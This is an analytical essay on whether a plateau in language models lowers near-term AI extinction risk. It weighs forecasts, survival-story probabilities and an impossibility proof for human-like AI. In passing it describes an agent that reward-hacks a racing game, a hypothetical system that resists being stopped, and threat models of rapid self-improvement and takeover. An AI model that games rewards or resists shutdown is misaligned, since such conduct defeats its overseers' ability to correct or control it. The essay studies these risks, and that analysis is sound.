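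LeCun also can't rely much on a successor being unlikely, because he is trying to build one. His company has raised $1.03 billion, and in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) he says its systems might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year. Fortune (2025) reported his earlier suggestion that world models might take about a decade to mature. He was already calm about AI before he started the company. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, recorded while he was still at Meta, the host summarised his view as being that people will create AGI one day, and that it will be good and stay under human control.

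The comparison with jets offers only limited reassurance. Jets became safe partly because engineers investigated crashes and changed their designs, and because regulators could ground unproven aircraft. This works as long as people survive the failures and learn from them. LeCun's claim also depends on developers having proper standards, which by his own account the companies behind the recent incidents did not meet. Calling the incidents "preventable" means that somebody could have stopped them, but the risk from a successor depends on how likely people are to prevent its failures.

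Brookings also gives a reason to worry even though the agents did what people asked. In its example, developers trained an agent to score points in a computer racing game, thinking this would teach it to win, but it went round in circles collecting points. A more capable system with a badly specified goal might resist people who tried to stop it, because being stopped would interfere with the goal. Brookings therefore thinks alignment must come before AGI, even though it expects AGI to be a long way off.

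LeCun's remark about gradual progress seems to conflict with his hope for "a complete change of the blueprints of intelligent systems", which Observer reported he expressed at the VivaTech conference in June. They could both hold if early versions of the new design are weak and take many years to scale up, but he hasn't argued that they would.

### When weakness is the danger

Marcus shares many of these doubts about language models but is less reassured by them. In 2023 he signed the letter calling for a pause, then declined to sign the statement on extinction. He told AFP, in an interview CGTN published as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown': AI sage Gary Marcus*, that he wasn't that concerned about extinction "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He was more worried that people were building systems they couldn't control well.

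He gave an example in which people use AI to manipulate financial markets, the victims wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute escalates into nuclear war. He doubted that this would cause extinction. Still, a nuclear war could bring down civilisation, and the scenario doesn't require AGI. If the scenario is at all plausible, it is a counterexample to step 2.

By December 2025 Gary Marcus was calling language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he says that "you can't really align them", and blames their lack of world models. A developer can instruct a model not to make things up or harm people, and it may still do either. So Marcus thinks the same flaw keeps language models from becoming AGI and makes them hard to control. Goertzel similarly thinks that systems closer to AGI would remedy many of the harms that language models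 cause, if people built them thoughtfully. On this view, a successor to language models might be both more powerful and easier to align.

LeCun disagrees with Marcus about control. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint, described earlier, that such training covers common questions but misses an endless supply of uncommon ones, which can include dangerous requests. El Louadi agrees with LeCun and claims that measured rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but he doesn't cite the measurements.

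Marcus concludes that we need "a much stronger solution to the alignment problem". His dress rehearsal metaphor also suggests this, since people hold a dress rehearsal to prepare for a performance they expect to happen.

### The plateau as a survival story

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, give the most careful account of how a plateau could save us. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A "survival story" is a way for one of the premises to be false. They examine four:

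- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that means to.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that each succeeds, in the order above, given that the ones before it have failed. Then

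P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people.

| Outlook | *t* | *c* | *a* | *o* | P(destruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
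| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The formula multiplies the probabilities of four failures, so disagreements about each one compound. The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each failure, and therefore by a factor of 6,561 on the probability of destruction. For someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, the philosophers put the risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, since a 75% chance of each failure gives 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

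The philosophers think the risk is probably at least 5%, and show how much confidence it takes to get below that. Suppose the two kinds of plateau together have an 80% chance of saving us. Powerful AI then has a 20% chance of arriving, and alignment or oversight must have at least a 75% chance of working to keep the total risk at 5% or less. The estimate depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A fifth story with a 50% chance of saving us would halve the moderate optimist's risk to about 3%, and the philosophers allow that there may be other stories.

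Their technical plateau is also a much stronger claim than the one sceptics usually make about language models. It covers every method of building AI, and they have in mind a period of a few thousand years. It even excludes systems that would let terrorists destroy humanity. They raise three objections to it:

- Once AI reaches roughly human level, people could use it to improve AI, and each improvement would speed up the next.
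- Superintelligence may be unnecessary, because millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and its weapons could come into conflict with us.
- Language models have improved predictably with more computation and have gained new abilities along the way.

These objections only slightly weaken the dead-end argument about the next ten years. Runaway improvement and large numbers of human-level systems both become possible only after somebody has built AGI. The trend in language models matters only if they can become AGI, which the sceptic denies at step 1. The philosophers' passing remark that a great deal of talent and money is going into AI, however, is relevant to step 3.

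They recognise that Marcus and others think AGI needs a fundamentally new design, but reply that this may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. They therefore concede that the objection may matter for near-term risk.

But it doesn't justify step 5. They agree that we would need to do very little if there were a strong technical plateau, and that safety researchers could then concentrate on lesser harms such as misinformation. However, they mean a barrier that nobody ever gets past. A plateau in language models might last only until someone finds a successor, and our survival would then depend on a ban, alignment or oversight. The values of *c*, *a* and *o* are all conditional on the technical barrier having failed, and they would be lower if people had counted on that barrier and done little to prepare.

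## Why some who expect a plateau remain worried

Some people think language models are a dead end and still expect AI to kill them. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) explains how the two beliefs fit together. Byrnes expects language models to fall short, yet he works full-time on the risk of human extinction from AI. One question in his Q&A-style post is whether a plateau would prove the worry wrong. He answers, "No no no, a million times no," and adds that he is annoyed to see this mistake so often.

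He writes about "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world. He thinks it's obvious that people will eventually build it, because a computer could in principle run algorithms like those of a human brain, a hundred times faster and in trillions of copies. An AI like that would also be an AGI.

### Byrnes's six routes

Byrnes sorts the forms this AI might take into six categories, from A, language models much as they are, to F, the systems least like them. People who assume that "scale is all you need" have A in mind. He gives A and B little weight, mainly for theoretical reasons. He also gives C little weight, but nervously, because it is broader and includes many possibilities he has never thought of. He considers E the most likely and suspects that no other full-time researcher on extinction risk even treats it as a possibility. In support of E, he points out that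 the brain's neural networks aren't "deep" in the way today's artificial ones are, and differ from them in other respects. Experts disagree about whether any of these differences matter. He gives F negligible weight.

A plateau, as he uses the word, rules out A and B and usually C. Progress on language models only has to slow enough that another route gets there first.

He studies the safety of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and uses a model of the world to choose actions that will earn more of them. Such a system could fall under C, D or E, and he thinks it makes little difference to safety which one. In a comment under the post, he said he had come to believe that AI needs reinforcement learning to become dangerous. He didn't count training on human ratings because, in his view, it only fine-tunes a model, whereas rewards are much more central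 to how a brain learns. Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which narrows this gap, but he still stood by the post in June 2026.

He won't argue publicly for his view that language models will fall short. He reasons that if he is right about what they lack, explaining it could help somebody build transformative AI sooner. Outsiders therefore can't check his version of step 1, only what he infers from it.

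### A case older than language models

The case for worrying about AI long predates language models, as Byrnes points out. Bengio, like LeCun a pioneer of deep learning, summarizes it in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He says that the world is racing to build entities that are smarter than people and pursue their own goals, and that nobody has a reliable way to make those goals compatible with ours. This would be just as worrying if the entities had learned from video instead of text. A plateau would delay such entities and give people more time to work on making them safe, but the delay wouldn't by itself make them any safer.

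Byrnes gives two examples of writers he thinks miss this. The blogger Venkatesh Rao concluded that a language model trained on internet text won't be a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body might be. Rao treated this as nearly enough to show that worrying about extinction is silly. Byrnes doubts that dangerous AI needs a body, but says that if it does, people will obviously build the robots too.

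His other example is Sarah Constantin. She agrees that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and perhaps impossible. She denies only that this will happen soon and through scaling language models. Byrnes thinks her post, *Why I am not an AI doomer*, should have had a different title. That's fair if "doom" means doom at any date. But for a question about the next ten years, Constantin disputes the right claim, and her view depends on step 3.

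Byrnes thinks he would be slightly less worried if type A systems could become transformative. He doesn't explain why, but he notes that much of the safety discussion about type A, such as the idea that a language model simulates characters, may not apply even to C. Some systems in C would instead raise older concerns, for instance that an agent might learn the wrong goal or seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Marcus and Goertzel, by contrast, hope that a successor would be easier to control than a language model. Nobody has a successor to test, so neither side can yet show that it is right.

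### How far ahead the confidence reaches

In April 2023 Byrnes said that people who shared his view could "feel pretty good" that transformative AI wouldn't arrive that year, and probably not in 2024 either, but should be increasingly uncertain after that. It didn't arrive in either year, as nearly everyone had predicted. Counted from October 2026, the same period of relative confidence would end around the middle of 2028.

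He reasons that AI is wildly different from what it was 10 or 20 years ago, so we should expect it to be just as different 10 or 20 years from now. He thinks that is more than enough time to invent, refine and scale up a technique that is undeveloped today or doesn't exist yet. The near term, as defined earlier, reaches only the lower end of this range, so his argument weakens confidence about 2040 more than confidence about 2031. He also argues only that this could happen. He gives no probability and writes that "nobody knows."

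Nobody has yet found a much better method, despite the money on offer, which is one reason to doubt that one exists. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier, but he finds a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak precedents for AI, since companies never paid thousands of engineers to search for a better suitcase. They would be stronger if nearly all AI engineers were pursuing the same approach, which is roughly what Alexander thinks.

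### Alexander's argument, piece by piece

The earlier list of discoveries that led to today's chatbots comes from the essay Astral Codex Ten published in May 2026. Alexander uses these discoveries to support several claims, and a reader could accept some without the others.

Alexander thinks AGI will probably share a lot with present systems. The human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence, and deep learning seems to him a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's kind of learning on a computer. The leading sceptics mostly agree about this. Nobody will have to reinvent whatever a successor shares with language models, but we can infer little from this about how long the rest will take. On Alexander's own list, 50 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from its descendant, the transformer.

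He also claims that a successor may arrive about as soon as other people expect AGI from language models. He estimates a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years, based on the time since the last big discovery. Even if researchers have already found the easy ideas, he argues, the time between advances should stay roughly constant because a field usually attracts more researchers as it ages. He adds that the number of researchers has grown faster in AI than in any earlier field.

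A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads the same history differently, arguing that a groundbreaking new design is unlikely because the transformer is the only major innovation of the past decade. But if such innovations come at random, once a decade on average, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is 1 − *e*^(−1), or about 63%. The argument would be stronger if AGI needed several such innovations, and the commenter also suggests that many steps may remain.

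The third claim is that companies would look for a new paradigm if language models stopped improving. Alexander thinks the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing one while extra computation still improves results. If it stopped doing so, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried out the proposals they already had. Then scaling would continue "from wherever it left off". A plateau would therefore raise the discovery rate, because the world's best-funded researchers would all start looking for a successor to language models at once.

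A commenter at Astral Codex Ten agreed that the laboratories won't commit fully to the search until scaling stalls, but thought they were already working hard on every available approach. If so, fewer promising ideas remain untried, and an estimate of a few months looks optimistic. Some proposals have also been around for years without catching on, and it is hard to tell whether companies neglected them or they don't work.

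A more serious problem is that something has to trigger the switch. The companies would notice if all improvement stopped. But in the kind of plateau Byrnes describes, extra spending would keep raising scores and revenue, so they might have no clear reason to change course, and the search for a successor might never get the sudden boost Alexander expects.

### A plateau followed by disaster

In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis, who posts on the forum LessWrong, predicts a plateau of about this kind. He doubts that any known way of improving language models will lead to AGI. He expects progress to continue, but less and less of it to make the models generally smarter. In his view, reinforcement learning will make them reliable at certain fixed tasks, but they will fail outside those tasks. He expects businesses to be using them as tools everywhere by the 2030s.

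He also thinks the laboratories can keep investors excited "for a very long time", because they have money, capable managers and some real products. Their bet on language models could succeed only with enormous amounts of computing power, so he expects them to keep raising money for the bet however poor the odds look. This is nearly the opposite of Alexander's few months of confusion.

Ruthenis's forecast is sceptical up to this point, but he then predicts that somebody will find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. It might be a slight change to language models or a completely new combination of neural networks and symbols, and it might come from a major laboratory or a start-up. "By default," he writes, "everyone will die in <1 year after that." He doesn't think many insights are missing, and he guesses that we have 5 to 15 years, which from March 2025 means between 2030 and 2040.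 He calls this a "fairly optimistic" view.

His forecast about language models now looks weaker. He wrote that software agents break down once a program becomes complex enough, but METR has since measured time horizons of at least 16 hours on tasks that are mostly in software. He had partly anticipated this objection, since he thought METR's tasks were unrealistically tidy compared with real work. He also warned that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might not hold. This evidence against a plateau is not reassuring, because if he is wrong about language models, AGI could come sooner than he thinks.

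### A giant laboratory or a small team

These authors all reject step 3, but they expect very different successors to language models. Alexander thinks the laboratories that build language models today will probably build the successor too, on the computers they already have, and that it will improve at about the rate language models did. On this view, the best way to forecast AI progress is to extend the trend in language models, even if language models themselves never reach the forecast level.

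Byrnes doesn't think the trend is much of a guide. He expects a different kind of system, and thinks that with better algorithms the computation that went into GPT-4, or far less, would be plenty. *Foom & Doom 1* describes an extreme version, associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little hardware. Someone who followed only the scores of language models would have no warning.

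A successor may start out less capable than the best language models, because new methods are often worse than mature ones at first. One Astral Codex Ten reader imagined an AI that could learn on the job but needed 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person picks up in 5 or 10, which would make it too slow a learner for anyone to use. A successor that used a language model as one of its parts, as Goertzel proposes, would start closer to the level that language models had reached. Byrnes's small team would start with something unimpressive and then need to improve it very quickly.

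The disagreement also affects estimates of when the danger is greatest. A commenter on *A Bear Case* argues that scaling will slow between about 2028 and 2034, because faster scaling takes exponentially more money. To the extent that advances depend on scaling, they are therefore more likely before 2030 than after. This matters a great deal if Alexander is right, but hardly at all if Byrnes is. Byrnes thinks a pause in large training runs could even backfire by pushing researchers towards better algorithms.

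Alexander's prediction of a short delay depends on large companies finding something they can scale, while Byrnes worries about a system that may need hardly any scaling, so their arguments shouldn't be combined as independent evidence for one forecast. But anyone who wants to establish step 3 has to show that both routes are unlikely, and the conflict between them doesn't show that either one is.

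### Preparing for a method nobody has found

Sceptics can answer that all of this concerns a machine nobody knows how to build. Engineers can estimate how often a known type of reactor will fail because they can inspect its plans and test its parts. They can't do this for a machine built by an unknown method, so any probability is a guess, and today's safety research may be useless for it. One critic at Astral Codex Ten complained that believers in AGI show little humility about what "we don't know". The critic wanted them to compare their forecasts with past failed predictions of doom and of new technologies, and to explain why they wouldn't have the same blind spots.

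The history of AI gives this complaint some support. Somebody could have argued in 1986 or 1996 that 20 years was enough time to invent and scale a new method, but nobody built transformative AI within 20 years of either date. Byrnes also keeps his best ideas private. He has his reasons, but sceptics can't be expected to give much weight to arguments they haven't seen.

"Near-term risk is low" is also an estimate about the same unknown method. A sceptic who thinks nobody can estimate how likely a successor is should give up step 4, because calling a successor unlikely is such an estimate.

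Even a record of failure supports a rough estimate of the chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). If we treat El Louadi's sixty years without a self-improving machine as six failed decades, the chance of one in the next decade is 1/8, or 12.5%. The rule is crude because it assumes that every possible success rate was equally likely at the start, and it doesn't account for how much bigger the field has become. It doesn't show that 12.5% is right, but a sceptic who prefers 1% needs evidence beyond the sixty years of failure.

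According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a "credible near-term risk" exists if there is even a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. In a forum exchange, someone told Byrnes that AI winters, periods when progress and funding dry up, had lasted 30 years before, and that AI might stall again. Byrnes reasoned similarly to the paper, agreeing that there was "no guarantee" against this but replying that a guarantee was "the wrong threshold". Bengio wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there's nothing to worry about. We couldn't demand that for every imaginable danger, so his standard is reasonable only if the chance of a successor to large language models isn't tiny.

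This reply supports taking precautions, but not Ruthenis's claim that everyone will probably die within a year of the discovery. The critic at Astral Codex Ten also objected that people defend a 10% or 25% risk in debate, then behave as if AGI were nearly certain, for example by moving money from starving children to AI research. Another reader answered that someone who believes the risk is 90% can honestly argue for "at least 10%" if that is enough to justify a particular policy. But that argument can't justify policies that would make sense only if the risk were higher than 10%.

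The sceptics have a stronger case about preparation. Byrnes noticed in 2023 that many people working on AI risk, when asked, gave a 50% chance or more to routes other than language models, but worked as if language models were the only possibility. His charitable explanation is that danger from language models would be more urgent and is easier to work on. If a plateau came, though, some of that work would turn out to address the wrong kind of AI.

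Researchers have already described several possible successors to large language models in some detail, including LeCun's design and the hybrids that Goertzel and Marcus favour. Safety researchers can look for problems in these designs before they work, as Byrnes does with model-based reinforcement learning. It would also be odd to promote one of them as the path to human-level intelligence and then say that the dangers of a successor are too vague to study.

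If researchers waited for the real design, they would know exactly what to study and avoid a lot of wasted effort. But waiting only works if they have enough time after they see the design. On Ruthenis's forecast, they would have less than a year.

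## How long the reprieve is supposed to last: "not soon" and "not ever"

A sceptic who says that AGI isn't coming may mean that language models will never get there, that no method will get there soon, or that no machine will ever get there. The first claim only repeats step 1. The second, "not soon", would make step 3 true for a while, and the third, "not ever", would make it true permanently.

An absolute limit on one method may not limit what other methods can achieve. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, gives the example of vacuum-tube computers. Physics guarantees that nobody will fit a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but that limit stopped mattering once engineers invented the transistor. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, adds that nobody has found a comparable physical law for language models. He suspects that something fundamental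 will stop them but has "no earthly idea" what it is. In March 2025 he thought that AGI within three years and a five-year plateau were both possible.

### The dates on offer

LeCun has made several of these claims. According to Brookings, he and Jacob Browning, another computer scientist, wrote in 2023 that training on language alone would never bring a system close to human intelligence, even if it went on "until the heat death of the universe". That claim is compatible with a different kind of system succeeding next year.

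Others make predictions about any kind of AI. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving car work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One forum writer put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further, saying in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that they have proved that building a human-like mind is practically impossible.

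| Who | When | Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browning and LeCun | 2023 | A system trained on language alone will "never" approximate human intelligence | Not with this method |
| LeCun | 2024 | General intelligence will take "years, maybe decades" | Not soon, perhaps |
| van Rooij and colleagues | 2024 | Human-like AI is computationally intractable | Not ever, in practice |
| El Louadi | 2025 | Misaligned superintelligence is "5-10+ years" away | Not soon |
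| Brookings | July 2025 | AGI "seems remote" and there is "plenty of time" | Not soon |
| LeCun | By 2025 | World models might take about a decade to mature | Not soon |
| Karpathy | 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | Not soon |
| Forum writer | October 2025 | The chance of AGI within seven years is well under 0.1% | Not soon |
| Marcus | 2026 | Superintelligence will arrive eventually | Not with this method |

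Several of these periods are short. Karpathy's decade, counted from 2025, ends in 2035, within the near term as defined here. That year is also the middle of the range Ruthenis gives, and he expects nearly everyone to die when the period ends. Karpathy's date is therefore no more comforting than Ruthenis's, and anyone reassured by it must have another reason to be calm about what happens when AGI arrives.

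LeCun's hopes for JEPA, his own method, also suggest a fairly short reprieve. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), he said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day match people in every domain. He gave no date for JEPA. He said a new idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did, but a range that wide could justify either urgency or patience.

LeCun more firmly rejected the idea that ten people working in secret could produce AGI within a few years. He called it "complete BS" because a problem this hard needs the whole scientific community. This directly challenges Byrnes's worry about a small team. But a secretive team can still read what everyone else publishes, and LeCun wants researchers to publish openly. If the community found most of the ideas, a small team might need to add only the last one.

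Marcus is the least committal about timing. He says a better idea might arrive tomorrow or take more than a decade, which is hardly a forecast and doesn't support step 3.

The forum writer's estimate would support step 3, but only until 2032. The writer was also only about 95% confident in it, and even a small doubt about the argument for such a low probability can raise that probability several times over. If the chance of AGI within seven years is 10% in the other 5% of cases, the overall chance is at least 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, which is still small but five times the stated ceiling of 0.1%.

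People can have long timelines without expecting a plateau. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far away, if they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Its example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

Sceptics can fairly point to a long history of excessive optimism. In the 1970s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. But forecasters have also underestimated progress. Carlini looked back at his talks from 2018 to 2021 and found that he had dismissed language models as toys. He had been fairly certain that predicting the next token would never produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. Because forecasters have erred in both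 directions, their mistakes are a good reason to widen a forecast, but not to move it earlier or later.

### A proof meant to cover every method

Only a "not ever" argument covers every possible successor to language models. If the proof by van Rooij and colleagues works, it rules out LeCun's design and Marcus's hybrids as well as language models, and nobody needs to estimate how quickly new approaches will be discovered.

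They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. She needs to find an algorithm *A*, with a program no longer than some limit *K*, such that

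Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation *s*, so Ingenia would score |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| by guessing. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If there are two possible behaviours and a person might show only one of them, she would score 50% by guessing. If *n* is 10,000 and ε(*n*) = 1/*n*², she needs to score only 50.000001%. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

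The researchers call a problem intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow too fast for any realistic method. At *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. (Like most results of this kind, theirs depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture that certain hard problems have no fast solution.)

The proof is by contradiction:

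1. Consider a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program can predict *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The puzzle is to say which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this puzzle is intractable.
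3. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method, *M*. Give *M* the pairs from the puzzle, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the human response.
4. Test the program that *M* returns on fresh pairs. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If a perfect program exists, *M* will find one that clearly beats chance. If no short program can beat chance, nothing that *M* returns will do so either. The best score therefore solves the puzzle.
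6. All of this is fast, so *M* would solve an intractable puzzle quickly. That is impossible, so *M* cannot exist.

In step 1, "noticeably better" means beating a coin toss by more than 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*)), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. In the hopeless case, no short program does this. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 1/2, the threshold is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Ingenia's margin of 10⁻⁸ is vastly larger, so enough tests can distinguish the two cases.

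The researchers conclude that today's apparently human-like systems are "decoys" that rigorous tests will expose. They expect the errors to persist however much the systems improve. They think anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

### Where the proof fails

According to Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the mistake is that *D* changes meaning partway through. At the start, *D* describes how people behave, but in step 3 it describes the pairs in the puzzle. Ingenia needed a method that could learn human behaviour, and nothing in the proof shows that the puzzle's pairs resemble it. Her method could work well on people and fail on the puzzle without contradiction.

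The proof does work if *M* must be able to learn from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. But then it only shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

Guerzhoy demonstrates the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. The proof works exactly as before and leads to the conclusion that no fast method can learn to recognise the images, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

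These tasks are learnable because their data have structure. Human chess moves, for example, nearly always obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy compares the error to a familiar one, assuming that a particular logic puzzle must be hard because the general problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions is hard. That problem becomes easy if each condition mentions only two items. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, so the real job must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they may also have made her job harder by requiring her to learn from distributions that no human would produce.

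He considers how someone might repair the proof. They could define human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition. They could instead look for a part of human behaviour that cannot be learned. A person can encrypt a message with a secret random key, for instance, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But the prediction is hard only because someone has hidden the key, so we learn little from it about how hard it is to build a mind.

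A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. Image recognition became practical when researchers used networks whose design suited natural images. A design that suits human behaviour equally well may exist, though Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find one, and he doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible. His rebuttal removes this proof as a guarantee against a successor, but the rate of discovery remains as uncertain as before.

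Even if the proof were sound, it would cover only machines that behave like people, and a dangerous machine needn't do so. Chess engines beat grandmasters without choosing moves the way they do. If a system could plan, persuade and do research better than we can, its differences from us wouldn't protect us.

### Minds beyond computation

Another "not ever" argument starts from Gödel's theorem, a result in logic from 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules powerful enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement *G* that the rules can't prove. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) sets out the argument that people can do what no such system can. Suppose a single machine captured all of a person's mathematical ability. The person could recognise that the machine's rules are sound and conclude that *G* is true. The machine couldn't prove *G*, so it didn't capture all of that ability.

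One standard reply is that people make mistakes, so our own reasoning may not be sound in the way the argument requires. Another is that we know only that *G* is true if the rules are sound, and we may be unable to establish that a very complicated set of rules is sound. A third is that a machine can also add *G* to its rules and carry on, much as the person did.

For catastrophe risk, a bigger problem is that the argument concerns an idealised mathematician, while hardly any of the intellectual work that AGI would have to match involves recognising Gödel statements. Vallor's argument from sentience, described earlier, has a similar weakness.

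### What the expert panel expects

The most detailed recent forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. It also surveys superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The experts answered with some care, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

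The survey that asked about AGI ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
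- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The dates assume that the panel does come to agree, so we have to multiply by 80% to get an overall chance:

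| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

(These are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two answers doesn't necessarily give the median expert's combined view.)

The next ten years, to late 2036, fall within the period to 2039, so the published figures imply a chance of at most about 20% over those ten years. They set no minimum, because they would fit an expert who put the whole 20% in 2028 or one who put it all in 2039. A more exact estimate would require an assumption about how the chance is spread over the years.

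The 20% also includes the chance of AGI from language models, so it isn't an estimate of what would happen after a plateau. If an expert thinks a plateau has probability *q*, their chance of AGI by 2039 given a plateau can be no higher than 20%/*q*. That limit is 25% for *q* = 0.8 and 40% for *q* = 0.5, and in both cases the chance could again be as low as zero.

The way the question is framed may make the forecast dates later than the arrival of dangerous AI. A system that a laboratory kept to itself wouldn't count, nor would one that cost ten times as much as a human worker or was very bad at even one occupation. The panel might also take years to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to an earlier question from the same panel because predicting how panellists will vote is different from giving the probability of the event. In this case, someone could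 be sure that AGI will arrive by 2045 and still doubt that most of the panel will say so by then.

The experts may also have underestimated near-term progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open and more than seven months of 2026 remained.

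Although the panel's median is 2050, its experts on average gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture, including an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of human beings. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of the catastrophes at issue here. But since the same panel gives AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050, at least some of its members seem to expect serious harm without AGI.

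### How "not soon" turns into "not ever"

A government can reasonably postpone some work if it believes AGI is 30 years away, and can cancel that work if it believes AGI is impossible. People often justify cancelling the work with evidence that AGI is decades away.

Brookings comes close to doing this. It says LeCun's "years, maybe decades" is probably the best summary of the prospects, then concludes that general intelligence "seems remote". By the end it repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation on Mars requires no action now, but general intelligence may be only years away, and Brookings itself supports continuing alignment research.

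"Plenty of time" also depends on how long the preparation takes. Suppose making AGI safe takes 15 years. We could then start as late as 2045 if AGI arrives in 2060, but we should have started in 2021 if it arrives in 2036. Brookings doesn't estimate either the time available or the time required, so it can't show that there is enough time.

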